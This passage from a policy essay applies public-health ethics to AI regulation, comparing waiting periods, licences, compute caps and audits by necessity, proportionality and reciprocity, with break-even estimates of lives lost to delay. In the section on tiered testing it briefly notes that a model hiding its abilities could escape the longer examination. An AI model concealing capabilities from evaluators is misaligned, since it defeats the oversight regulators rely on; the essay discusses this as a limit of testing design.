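Bostrom's earlier work went to the opposite extreme. Häggström quotes his 2013 estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. By that estimate, a delay that led to a million deaths would be justified if it cut the risk by a hundred-millionth of a percentage point. Almost any restriction that reduced the risk at all would pass. One LessWrong commenter calls it ghastly to count future people so heavily that everyone now alive barely matters.

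Governments seem to give future people some weight, though less than their current citizens. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and store nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that they spend much more on the current population and leave large debts to the next generation. Public health also gives future people some weight, since a campaign to eradicate a disease is partly for people who aren't born yet.

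Bostrom's case for haste depends on giving future people almost no weight. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. For people willing to give up half, the wait was at least 28 years in every case.

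### A break-even sum for a delay

A government deciding whether to require a 60-day wait needs a rough estimate of the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest cut in the chance of catastrophe that would make up for the harm done by the delay. It can make this estimate without a theory of when to launch superintelligence.

The simplest version counts only lives. Suppose D people die each year, AI would eventually prevent a fraction f of those deaths, and a restriction postpones this by T years. The delay then costs f × D × T lives. If a catastrophe would kill all N people alive, cutting its probability by Δ saves Δ × N lives on average. The two sides are equal when:

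Δ = f × D × T / N

The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion. The count of 63 million deaths a year is close to other estimates. Bostrom's 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute, lists 8.3 billion people and 7.7 deaths per thousand, or about 64 million deaths a year.

If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, which is purely an assumption, it would save 6.3 million lives a year. A 60-day delay would then cost about 1.04 million lives. Dividing by 8.2 billion gives 0.013%, so the delay would break even if it cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.013 percentage points, or about 1 in 7,900. A ten-year delay would cost 63 million lives and need a cut of 0.77 points. The result scales directly with the length of the delay and the share of deaths prevented:

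| Length of delay | AI prevents 1% of deaths | 10% of deaths | Nearly all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.0013 points | 0.013 points | 0.13 points |
| 90 days | 0.0019 points | 0.019 points | 0.19 points |
| 9 months | 0.006 points | 0.06 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 years | 0.08 points | 0.8 points | 8 points |

These numbers are harder to meet if the danger was small to begin with. The median AI researcher in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. At that level, a 60-day wait would have to remove only 0.25% of the risk, and a ten-year delay about 15%. The superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. At that level, a 60-day wait would have to remove about 3% of the risk, and a ten-year delay would lose more lives than it could save even if it removed all of it. People who disagree this much about the danger can therefore still agree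 on a 60-day wait, but not on a ten-year delay.

#### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone. If it killed 1% of people, as an engineered pandemic might, a 60-day delay would need to cut its probability by 1.3 percentage points instead of 0.013. That is a much harder standard to meet, although smaller catastrophes may also be more likely.

Counting years of life instead of lives moves the result the other way. A person saved by a new drug at 75 might gain 10 years, while the average victim of a catastrophe would lose about 40. The break-even point for 60 days then falls to about 0.003 points. This correction disappears if AI ends ageing, because a 75-year-old would then have centuries to lose, like everyone else.

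Bostrom notes that new treatments would have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world, so death rates would probably fall slowly. This doesn't by itself make a delay less harmful, because if every later step also happens 60 days late, patients as a whole lose the same 60 days. A delay does less harm if medicine is short of trials rather than ideas, since a new discovery would have had to wait for a trial anyway, or if cures come from specialised models that the restriction doesn't cover. A commenter on LessWrong thinks the whole debate neglects the second possibility because it considers only superintelligence or no progress.

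This calculation understates the harm of delay because it omits non-fatal illness, lost income, and the chance that better AI would help prevent a war or a natural pandemic. It also understates the benefit of delay because it omits future generations and outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their lives. Finally, it assumes that the delay reduces the risk, although nobody has shown this for a catastrophe.

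#### Is a late cure a harm?

Some people would give deaths from delay less weight, or none. One LessWrong commenter argued that slower medical progress is a forgone benefit, not a harm. On this view, a factory whose fumes cause cancer harms people, but a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure does not harm the patients who die. Another commenter replied that someone who blocks a cure has harmed a patient who then dies of the disease, whatever they call it.

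A government that forbids a company from continuing its work is more like the person who steps in than the scientist who retires. But it would be acting because the work endangers other people, which is a much better reason than most. The distinction between stepping in and retiring matters less under the five conditions than it would in court, because proportionality covers all of a policy's good and bad effects. Officials may give less weight to a death they fail to prevent than to one they cause, but they still have to count it.

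### Why a favourable sum is not enough

Suppose officials conclude from these numbers that a restriction would prevent ten times as many deaths as it would cause. They would still have to show that no milder measure would work as well. Childress and colleagues kept the necessity condition so that a favourable balance alone could not justify coercion.

Comparing the deaths a restriction averts with the deaths its delays cause is not a complete test of proportionality, because it leaves out liberty. Nobody can convert a researcher's freedom to pursue an idea into a number of lives. The omission is minor when a company has to wait two months, but serious when a treaty forbids a scientist to study better training methods, even if the delay causes few deaths.

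Averages can also hide the worst outcomes. Selgelid thought a government could reasonably refuse bird flu research that slightly reduced expected deaths but added a small chance of a far deadlier pandemic. A government with the same attitude could accept an AI restriction expected to cause slightly more deaths than it prevents, because the deaths from delay would be spread over time while those from a catastrophe would come all at once. To be consistent, it would also have to consider whether the restriction itself might lead to a disaster.

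A favourable calculation does not settle the case for launching. Even if all of Bostrom's inputs were correct, a developer who accepted a 19% risk would still be endangering the lives of people who never agreed to it. Mill's harm principle gives the state a reason to intervene in that case, even if the survivors would live much longer.

### The three cases

A waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays benefits the least. The table probably overstates the delay, because Amodei's rule would let a company sell the new model immediately. Doctors and drug researchers could use it during the wait, and AI researchers could continue working with older models. The timing also fits Bostrom's analysis, since evaluators would be studying a finished system. If the rule applied three times a year, the waits would total 180 to 270 days, and together they would have to cut the risk by up to 0.04 to 0.06 points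 to be justified. That is a small reduction for anyone who puts the danger at 1% or more. The waiting period is probably proportionate if it reduces the risk of catastrophe at all, though it might not be if an agency kept extending it.

A licence is harder to judge because nobody knows how long approval would take. Unlike the waiting period, it keeps a new model from patients and scientists as well as from criminals. If AI would prevent a tenth of deaths, each month of delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.006 percentage points. A regulator that took a month over most models and held back the few that failed a test for dangerous skills would probably meet that condition. One that took two years over every model probably wouldn't, especially since a licence mainly delays misuse, which is more likely to kill some people than everyone. Bostrom's testing model supports the basic design,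 because a decision that depends on test results does better than a fixed delay, but he warns that officials would struggle to write precise enough criteria.

An international compute cap would delay far more benefits than the other measures. It would act mostly in Bostrom's first phase, before the dangerous system exists, whereas he thinks extra time improves safety more just after that point. Neither of the published schemes sets an end date. If a cap lasted ten years and AI would otherwise have prevented a tenth of deaths in that time, the cap would have to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to offset the lives lost to the delay. A well-enforced cap could do this if the risk is several per cent, but nobody who accepts the superforecasters' estimate could justify it by counting only people alive today. Smaller specialised models would stay legal, which would preserve some medical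 progress.

Bostrom also warns that if chips and training methods keep improving during a long pause, while large training runs are illegal, developers could make a sudden leap once the cap ends. A critic on LessWrong replied that a proper pause would stop that progress too, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty does restrict such research. But this fixes the problem by taking away more liberty, which makes the cap harder to justify. Supporters of a cap haven't yet shown that it is proportionate. Their case would be stronger if they showed that the risk is at least a few per cent and named the safety work that the extra years would make possible.

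## Whether a milder measure would do

Supporters of a compute cap, a licence or a waiting period also have to show that nothing milder would work as well. Critics have suggested alternatives such as resilience and liability. These are hard to compare with a restriction because people can disagree about which measure is milder and what counts as working as well.

### What the condition compares

In *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics* (2017), the bioethicists Timothy Allen and Michael Selgelid argue that these two conditions of the Childress framework are logically equivalent, because each depends on whether an equally effective measure would infringe less on liberty, privacy, justice and other values.

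Allen and Selgelid argue that necessity and least infringement can't be kept apart by using necessity to choose the kind of measure, such as a tax rather than a ban, and least infringement to choose its degree. They give two examples about sugary drinks. In the first, a tax of 1,000,000% raises the price of a drink to about $30,000, which amounts to a ban. In the second, a 20% tax on large drinks, charged only in the poorest areas, prevents as much obesity as a nationwide ban would. A tax is usually milder than a ban, but this one falls entirely on the people who are worst off, so the ban may infringe less overall. Officials therefore have to compare specific measures, taking all their effects into account. Likewise, a licence that takes two years to obtain restricts an AI developer far more than a 60-day wait.

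The necessity condition also ranks only measures that are equally effective. Allen and Selgelid imagine an education campaign that produces 10 units of benefit and 1 of burden, and a quarantine that produces 20 of benefit and 10 of burden. Education has the better ratio but achieves half as much, so the necessity condition doesn't favour it. Officials have to choose between them on proportionality, where quarantine is slightly better, with a net benefit of 10 against 9. By the same reasoning, an audit that imposed little burden and removed a tenth of the danger from AI would not make a licence unnecessary if the licence removed half.

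The condition can mislead when officials want to use several measures together. Quarantine slows the spread of a disease, while medicines help people who are ill. If officials could use only the least infringing way to protect public health, they would have to give up one of the two. Allen and Selgelid would apply the condition separately to each specific aim. In AI, a licence is meant to keep dangerous abilities from the public, and a waiting period is meant to expose faults before a model helps to build its successor, so having one doesn't automatically make the other unnecessary.

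Supporters of a restriction could define its aim so narrowly that nothing else would achieve it, which is the same loophole Lipsitch found in the rules for virus research. If the aim is "to prevent any training run above 10²⁵ operations", a compute cap is necessary by definition. The aim has to be stated as preventing a harm, not as a description of the restriction.

#### When nobody knows if the milder measure works

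David Resnik argued that banning trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease, might be unnecessary because education and labelling might work equally well. He wanted governments to wait for better evidence before imposing bans. James Wilson and Angus Dawson replied that people would very probably die while governments waited.

Childress and colleagues don't require that wait, because supporters of coercion can often meet the burden of moral proof with good reasons alone. Allen and Selgelid doubt that the burden should rest on those supporters. Anyone who says labels would work as well as a ban is also making a factual claim and should offer evidence for it.

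Critics of a restriction owe some evidence too. Someone who prefers resilience over a licence, for instance, has to explain how it would protect people just as well against an engineered pandemic. But if neither side had to prove anything, a government that knew nothing about the alternatives could choose coercion. It seems better to keep the burden of proof on the government and let it meet that burden with reasons rather than a completed trial.

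### A ladder of AI measures

In *Public Health: Ethical Issues* (2007), the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, arranged public health policies on an "intervention ladder", where a government needs a stronger justification for each higher rung. The lowest rung is doing nothing or only monitoring the situation. The next two are informing people and making healthy choices easier, for example by building cycle lanes. The rungs above those are changing the default option, offering incentives, and using disincentives such as cigarette taxes. The top two are restricting choice and eliminating it, as when a government isolates infectious patients by force.

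There is no standard equivalent for AI, but one can arrange the main proposals in a similar way, by how much freedom each would usually take from a developer:

| Rung | What the developer loses | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secrecy about safety plans and incidents | Laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| Outside audit | Sole control over checks on its safeguards | Illinois law; voluntary White House Accord |
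| Embedded evaluators | Privacy inside the company | Voluntary at Anthropic |
| Liability | Money, after harm has happened | Existing negligence and product liability law |
| Licence | Freedom to release a model without approval | MONITOR Act, introduced |
| Waiting period | Use of its newest model for some research | Amodei's proposal |
| Compute cap | Freedom to train larger models | Proposed treaty |
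| Ban | Freedom to build a type of AI at all | Calls to prohibit superintelligence |

The ladder's order is rough. Liability forbids nothing, but a large enough damages award could bankrupt a company. A waiting period that lets a company sell its new model at once may well be milder than a licence that keeps the model off the market. The ladder also ranks measures only by how much they restrict people. Under the necessity condition, a measure on a lower rung is preferable only if it protects people equally well.

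#### What governments already require

Existing American rules are mostly on the bottom two rungs. The California and New York laws date from late 2025 and the Illinois law from mid-2026 (KPMG 2026). According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, such laws are converging on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will manage severe risks. Brookings says that with SB 53, California chose transparency over restrictions on what models may do, hoping to produce information that later policy will need. Casper and colleagues recommend a similar approach as a first step.

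States could have made more use of liability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found that after the fight over SB 1047, several state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less.

The Illinois law, SB 315, goes further by requiring independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. Large developers in Illinois must also run an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns, give monthly updates to any employee who raised one, and send quarterly summaries to their officers and directors. These duties could reveal a problem the company would rather hide, but they are less useful when everyone already knows about a danger and the company wants to go ahead anyway.

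The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 made broader promises, but nobody can enforce them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
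- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them.

Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. In early December his AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still calls the accord nonbinding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January. The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors before they settle the standards to audit against.

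An executive order in June asked for something closer to a licence. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of government access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month is enough for many tests of hacking ability, but METR needed more than two months for each of its recent reviews of Anthropic's evidence.

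Nobody yet knows whether audits work well enough to make licences unnecessary. The Illinois law is a few months old, and the first auditors under the Accord have barely started, if the companies have hired them at all. Under the Childress framework, supporters of licences don't have to wait for the results, but they need a reason to expect that audits will fall short. Their best reason is that an auditor can report a danger but cannot stop a company from releasing the model.

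### Fitting the tests to the danger

A regulator can also make a measure milder without moving to a lower rung, by demanding less from developers whose models are probably harmless. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues published *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* in *Science* in 2026. The lead writers work for the European AI Office, which supervises the most advanced models under the EU's AI Act, but they write in a personal capacity. Since August 2025 the Act has required the developers of those models to test them for serious risks to society. EU law requires the regulator's demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced, which correspond roughly to effectiveness, necessity and proportionality.

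Mougan and colleagues call a test effective if it provides information about a particular risk. A suitable test is realistic, rigorous and tied to that risk, and it can detect changes between models. A regulator learns very little from a test that every new model passes. The burden of a test includes the money, computing and staff time it takes, and its intrusion on the developer's business. A test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information with a lower burden.

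If we plot every suitable test by its burden and its effectiveness, the necessary ones form a curve known as a Pareto frontier. On this curve, a more effective test is always more burdensome. The necessity condition rules out every test off the curve but doesn't determine which test on it to use, which is the limitation Allen and Selgelid identified. Regulators have to decide by weighing burden against effectiveness, and Mougan and colleagues think the choice should depend on how dangerous the model seems, how confident the regulator is in that estimate, and how much the developer can afford.

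They illustrate this with a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is a cheap test that points the model to the piece of code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, while a pass means only that the model needs further testing. BountyBench is closer to the conditions security experts work in and covers more kinds of task, but it takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and seems to be the most expensive. Each test is the least burdensome way to learn a particular thing, so all three can be necessary. A regulator might start every model on HonestCyberEval and require the others only when there are signs of danger.

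Licensing could work the same way. Most models would need only a quick check, and only the few that did worryingly well on it would need the long examination. But a model that hid its ability would avoid the long examination, so the method suits misuse better than hidden misalignment. Mougan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to weigh the information a check provides against the burden it imposes, so a regulator still has to use judgement.

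### How delay left Britain with fewer options

Whether a milder measure is enough can change within weeks. On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to keep their distance from others and to isolate if they or someone in their household might be infected. A week later it ordered them to stay at home. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), from the official UK Covid-19 Inquiry, rejects the criticism that this order was wrong, on the grounds that by late March the alternative was an unacceptable number of deaths.

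But the Inquiry blames the UK's four governments for reaching that point. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* calls February 2020 "a lost month". She thinks that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come when there were fewer cases, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably not necessary at all. The governments also lacked a system that could test enough people and trace their contacts, which made a lockdown more likely, and they entered the lockdown with no strategy for ending it.

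The Inquiry's best-known figure comes from modelling, which suggests that a compulsory lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. This is a reason to have used the harsh measure sooner, but it doesn't show that a milder one would have been enough. Hallett says only that the milder measure might have worked.

The evidence from later in the year is better because Britain's governments tried different measures. Scotland responded to outbreaks quickly with strict local measures, and Hallett finds that this avoided a nationwide lockdown there in the autumn. Wales imposed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown too late to have much effect. England had no circuit breaker in September and October and went into a second national lockdown on 5 November. Scotland and England differ in other ways too, and Scotland's success lasted only until the winter,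 when a more contagious variant brought back severe restrictions.

A critic in UnHerd (2025), a British opinion magazine, accuses the Inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths. If that research shows that compulsion had little effect beyond that of people's own caution, the estimate of 23,000 deaths is too high. But that would strengthen the case for early, mild measures, because advice and warnings would have achieved most of what the lockdown did.

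Contact tracing is the closest parallel with AI. A government that can't tell who is infected has to keep everyone at home, and a regulator that can't tell which models are dangerous may have to restrict them all. It takes time to train evaluators, set up incident reporting and develop ways to verify how companies use their chips. If governments don't start until a model has caused a disaster, a ban may be the only measure they can impose quickly. Anyone who dislikes harsh restrictions therefore has a reason to support milder measures now.

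The argument is weaker support for harsh measures taken early. Officials in March 2020 could estimate how much harm another week of delay would do. Nobody can make that estimate for AI, so "it will be worse if we wait" could justify almost any restriction. If the danger turns out to be small or distant, an unneeded audit wastes some money, while an unneeded ten-year cap could lead to millions of deaths by delaying new medicines. People who want to halt AI research immediately think that the time for mild measures has already passed, as it had in Britain by 23 March.

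### How much safety work is left?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether a milder measure would be enough. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully companies train, inspect and release their models, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, in which the chance of disaster is fixed. He wants to slow down enough to make those choices well, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

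Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI do what people intend. The American lead over China is much shorter than the time required, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without falling behind.

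The group likes the waiting period but expects it to achieve little alone. Using its forecasting model, it estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. This estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks. The six-week postponement of the company's next pretraining run delays dangerous abilities by only 2 or 3 days. All these estimates are very uncertain.

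Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If it takes six more generations of models to reach one that nobody can stop, and all progress halts during each wait, humanity would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. Lifland's estimate is lower still, presumably because companies would keep working with their older models. Häggström also believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its rivals do. That argument concerns what Anthropic owes everyone else and doesn't show what a government may compel. But if 14-day waits delay things so little, a voluntary wait can't replace a longer one required by law.

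Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that careful work will be enough. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but he has doubts about much more capable models, which nobody has experience with.

Both sides take the danger seriously, and both support risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period. They disagree about how quickly safety work reduces the risk, which Bostrom calls *g* in his model. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and "very small" means 1%, reaching that level would take a little over 3 years if safety work removes half the remaining risk each year, and about 22 years if it removes a tenth. To get there in two years, researchers would have to remove 68% of the remaining risk each year. Neither side has published such a rate in the exchange, though "a year or two" and "many years" imply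 very different ones.

The evidence doesn't show which of them is right. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a reason to doubt that the work is nearly done, but not evidence that the rest will take fifteen years rather than three. Developers could find out more by planting known faults in each new generation of models and recording how many the outside evaluators find. Amodei's view would look more plausible if evaluators found a growing share as models became more capable, while a shrinking share would make the case for a long slowdown much stronger.

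### What could replace each measure

The obvious substitute for the waiting period is to use embedded evaluators without any wait. They might find the same faults, but by then the company could have used the model for weeks to design its successor. An audit has the same drawback, and liability comes later still. No milder measure seems to achieve the rule's specific aim, so a mandatory wait probably meets the necessity condition for models that really are much more capable. The rule could still be made milder by letting the wait end early. If evaluators had full access and finished in 50 days without finding a problem, making the company wait until day 60 would protect nobody.

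A closer alternative to a licence is the power to block a release, which the FRONTIER Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would give officials. Combined with mandatory testing and a month's notice, that power could stop most of the releases a licence would stop, without making developers of harmless models wait for approval. The two differ mainly when officials are slow, because a blocking power allows a model to be released before it has been reviewed. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, officials can still order its withdrawal, although some harm may have happened by then. They can't recall downloaded weights. A licence is therefore easiest to defend for the release of downloadable weights and for models that score high on a first test of dangerous skills. For every other frontier model, testing with a power to block would probably work as well, so a universal licence would fail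 the condition.

Whether a compute cap is necessary depends mostly on how long the remaining safety work would take, on which Amodei and Lifland disagree. If it would take a year or two, waiting periods and a power to block unsafe models might provide enough time, and the cap would be needlessly harsh. If it would take a decade, no milder measure would provide nearly that long, and the necessity condition gives no reason to reject the cap. The cap's supporters believe in good faith that it is necessary and have some reasons for thinking so, but their main reason is an untested estimate.

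Governments would also have to compare the cap with milder limits on computing. Lifland favours capping the compute companies use for AI research, leaving the rest for serving customers. That could slow the growth of dangerous abilities while burdening the public less than a cap on every training run would. But an inspector can more easily measure how much a chip calculates than determine what the calculation is for, so the milder cap may be harder to enforce between countries that don't trust each other. Governments could test both kinds of inspection on a few data centres now, without capping anything.

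## Fair burdens, public reasons and an end date

A government can choose the mildest measure that works and still mistreat the people it restricts. In 1900, San Francisco health officials responded to plague with a quarantine that they enforced only against Chinese residents, until a federal court stopped them. Some kind of quarantine may have been justified, but not one enforced that way.

By 2009, public health ethicists were arguing that reciprocity should be one test of how a state carries out a restriction. They thought it limits how far the state may go, because confining people without supporting them is wrong even when the disease is real. They also thought it helps keep people complying once the restriction causes hardship.

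Quarantine pay illustrates both claims. Someone who loses wages by staying at home is paying for other people's safety, so the state owes them help. They are also more likely to stay at home if they can afford to. In a 2006 American survey about pandemic flu, 94% of people said they would stay at home for seven to ten days if they caught it. But only 57% said they would stay away from work at officials' request if their employer told them to come in, and about 35% said they would go in. Fewer people expected to comply with longer absences. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody can measure how much Toronto's support for people in quarantine contributed to its high compliance.

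Reciprocity also requires individuals not to knowingly infect others, and a state may refuse compensation to those who do. In return, the state owes people in quarantine a hearing, a way to appeal, and an order with an expected length and a review date. An open-ended order violates reciprocity even if the compensation is generous.

### Who would bear the cost of an AI pause

Hardly anyone has worked out what reciprocity would require for AI, so the answers have to come from comparing each group with people in quarantine. It matters whether the group created the danger, whether it chose the risk, and whether it is giving something up for everyone else.

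Frontier developers have a weak claim to compensation. A factory that has to stop polluting a river can't charge the town for its losses, and a company that builds a possibly dangerous model is in a similar position. The company is still owed clear rules and a fair hearing. Investors also have a weak claim, because they accepted the risk of new regulation in return for a chance of profit. Many people hold AI shares through pension funds without choosing them, but governments usually deal with such widespread losses through ordinary taxes and benefits.

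Small developers have a better claim when a broad rule covers their harmless models. They are like the thousands of people in Toronto who stayed at home and never fell ill. A government could pay for their safety tests, decide their cases quickly or exempt them. The Great American AI Act, a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have required large developers to have independent audits twice a year. Smaller ones would only have had to publish a report with each release, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and avoid knowingly false statements.

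*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* argues that this is sensible but could let a well-funded company with no revenue escape the heavier duties. Its example is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build superintelligence. Exemptions should therefore depend on how dangerous a developer's models could be, not on its sales. Free testing would also weaken the complaint that regulation protects the leading companies.

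Patients have the strongest claim because they neither created the danger nor chose the risk. They are also the hardest to compensate, because nobody could identify which of them a delay had harmed, so help would have to go to patients as a group. Regulators could let hospitals use a model under supervision while its licence is pending, much as some seriously ill people can take unapproved drugs. Governments could also pay for more clinical trials.

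A government could also try to save as many lives as would be lost to the delay. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the best health programmes in poor countries save a life for very roughly $5,000. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, a 60-day delay would lead to 1.04 million deaths. Saving that many lives would cost about $5 billion at GiveWell's estimate, and probably much more in practice because the cheapest opportunities would run out. This would improve the balance of lives under proportionality, but it would not compensate the people who lost out, since most of those saved would be other people.

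An international compute cap would particularly burden poorer countries. Most have no frontier developer, and a cap could stop them from ever having one while richer countries kept the models they had already built. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries that renounced nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy. A compute treaty could offer access to existing models, a share of monitored computing power and seats on the panel that sets the ceiling. Like quarantine pay, these benefits would improve compliance as well as fairness, because a country that gained nothing from the treaty would have little reason to search its own data centres for violations.

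### What the public says about slowing AI

Public justification requires reasons that people could in principle accept, so a poll cannot establish whether a measure meets this requirement, though it can show which worries people already have.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026 with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and most of the rest said the pace was about right. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast.

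A CBS News poll the same month, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That preference fits a waiting period better than a cap with no end date, although neither finding shows whether people would support a particular law once they knew its drawbacks.

People who think AI is moving too fast may want different things. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a Minnesota truck driver whose main fear was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A 60-day wait before a model may assist AI research would do little for him. In the AP-NORC survey they report, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said this about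 competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

The survey also found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. Officials who impose a restriction therefore can't expect people to take their word that it is needed.

By contrast, the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised and Hunt supports, would require strong public support to end a ban on developing superintelligence, but not to impose one. Ending the ban would also require broad scientific agreement on safety and control.

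Supporters of the ban can argue that a developer needs the public's agreement because building superintelligence would endanger everyone. That is a good argument about the launch, but Childress and colleagues would still require the government to justify the ban to the researchers it stops.

The two conditions are also too vague to use as written. If scientific agreement meant nine in ten AI researchers, slightly more than a tenth could keep the ban in place forever. Strong support in the United States would not show what people in India or Nigeria think. A law based on the statement would have to specify which scientists decide, which countries' people count, and how much support is enough.

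### Reasons too dangerous to publish

Officials sometimes can't give their full reasons without helping the people they fear. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had told the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

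By then the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, had asked the companies to pause such research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News based on unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic had been holding off since October, Google had stopped in November and OpenAI had paused too. The NSA was considering further rules, under which researchers would need security clearances for sensitive work and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

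Strictly speaking, a request is not a restrictive AI measure, because a company can refuse it, but refusing may be difficult. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that needs the same officials to accept its next model has a strong reason to cooperate. VandeHei approves, though, of how the government handled the cryptography findings.

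Keeping the methods secret is easy to justify. Publishing them could help attackers while banks and hospitals still relied on the weaker systems, and Childress and colleagues allow officials to withhold information for a time in cases like this. There was also some reason to conceal the pause, since attackers who heard of it would have known there was something to look for. That reason became much weaker on 2 December, when the NSA publicly urged a faster move to the newer standards. In their statement three days later, the companies still did not mention a pause or say when one would end.

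The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts secrecy about dangerous findings but objects to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the argument with approval in their statement.

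This is an objection about necessity, because withholding a discovery restricts researchers less than forbidding them to look for it. Withholding may not work as well, however, because a discovery can be stolen once it has been made. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work.

The value of the pause therefore depends on how soon others would make the same discoveries. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a pause of that length uses up about two-thirds of the lead, and defenders get no new warnings in the meantime. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the NSA's plan is bound to fail because foreign companies would carry on: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive,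 Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions, but that doesn't show that this decision was a good one.

A pause of a few weeks while the NSA assessed the findings seems defensible. A longer pause with no announced scope or end is much harder to justify. The clearance rule would also heavily burden foreign researchers, some of whom could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. They would have a stronger claim to compensation than their employers, because they would be giving up their own research for other people's security.

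### What independent review can replace

A government that must keep its evidence for a restriction secret can still tell the public that the restriction exists, what law permits it, what kind of harm it should prevent, when it expires and who has checked the evidence. People can then judge whether the arrangement is reasonable without seeing the evidence.

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how an outside check can help. METR saw examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, and said they made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't verify this, but without the review they wouldn't know which way the omitted evidence pointed. METR still depended on Anthropic for access, so a reviewer with legal powers should be able to demand documents that a company would prefer not to share.

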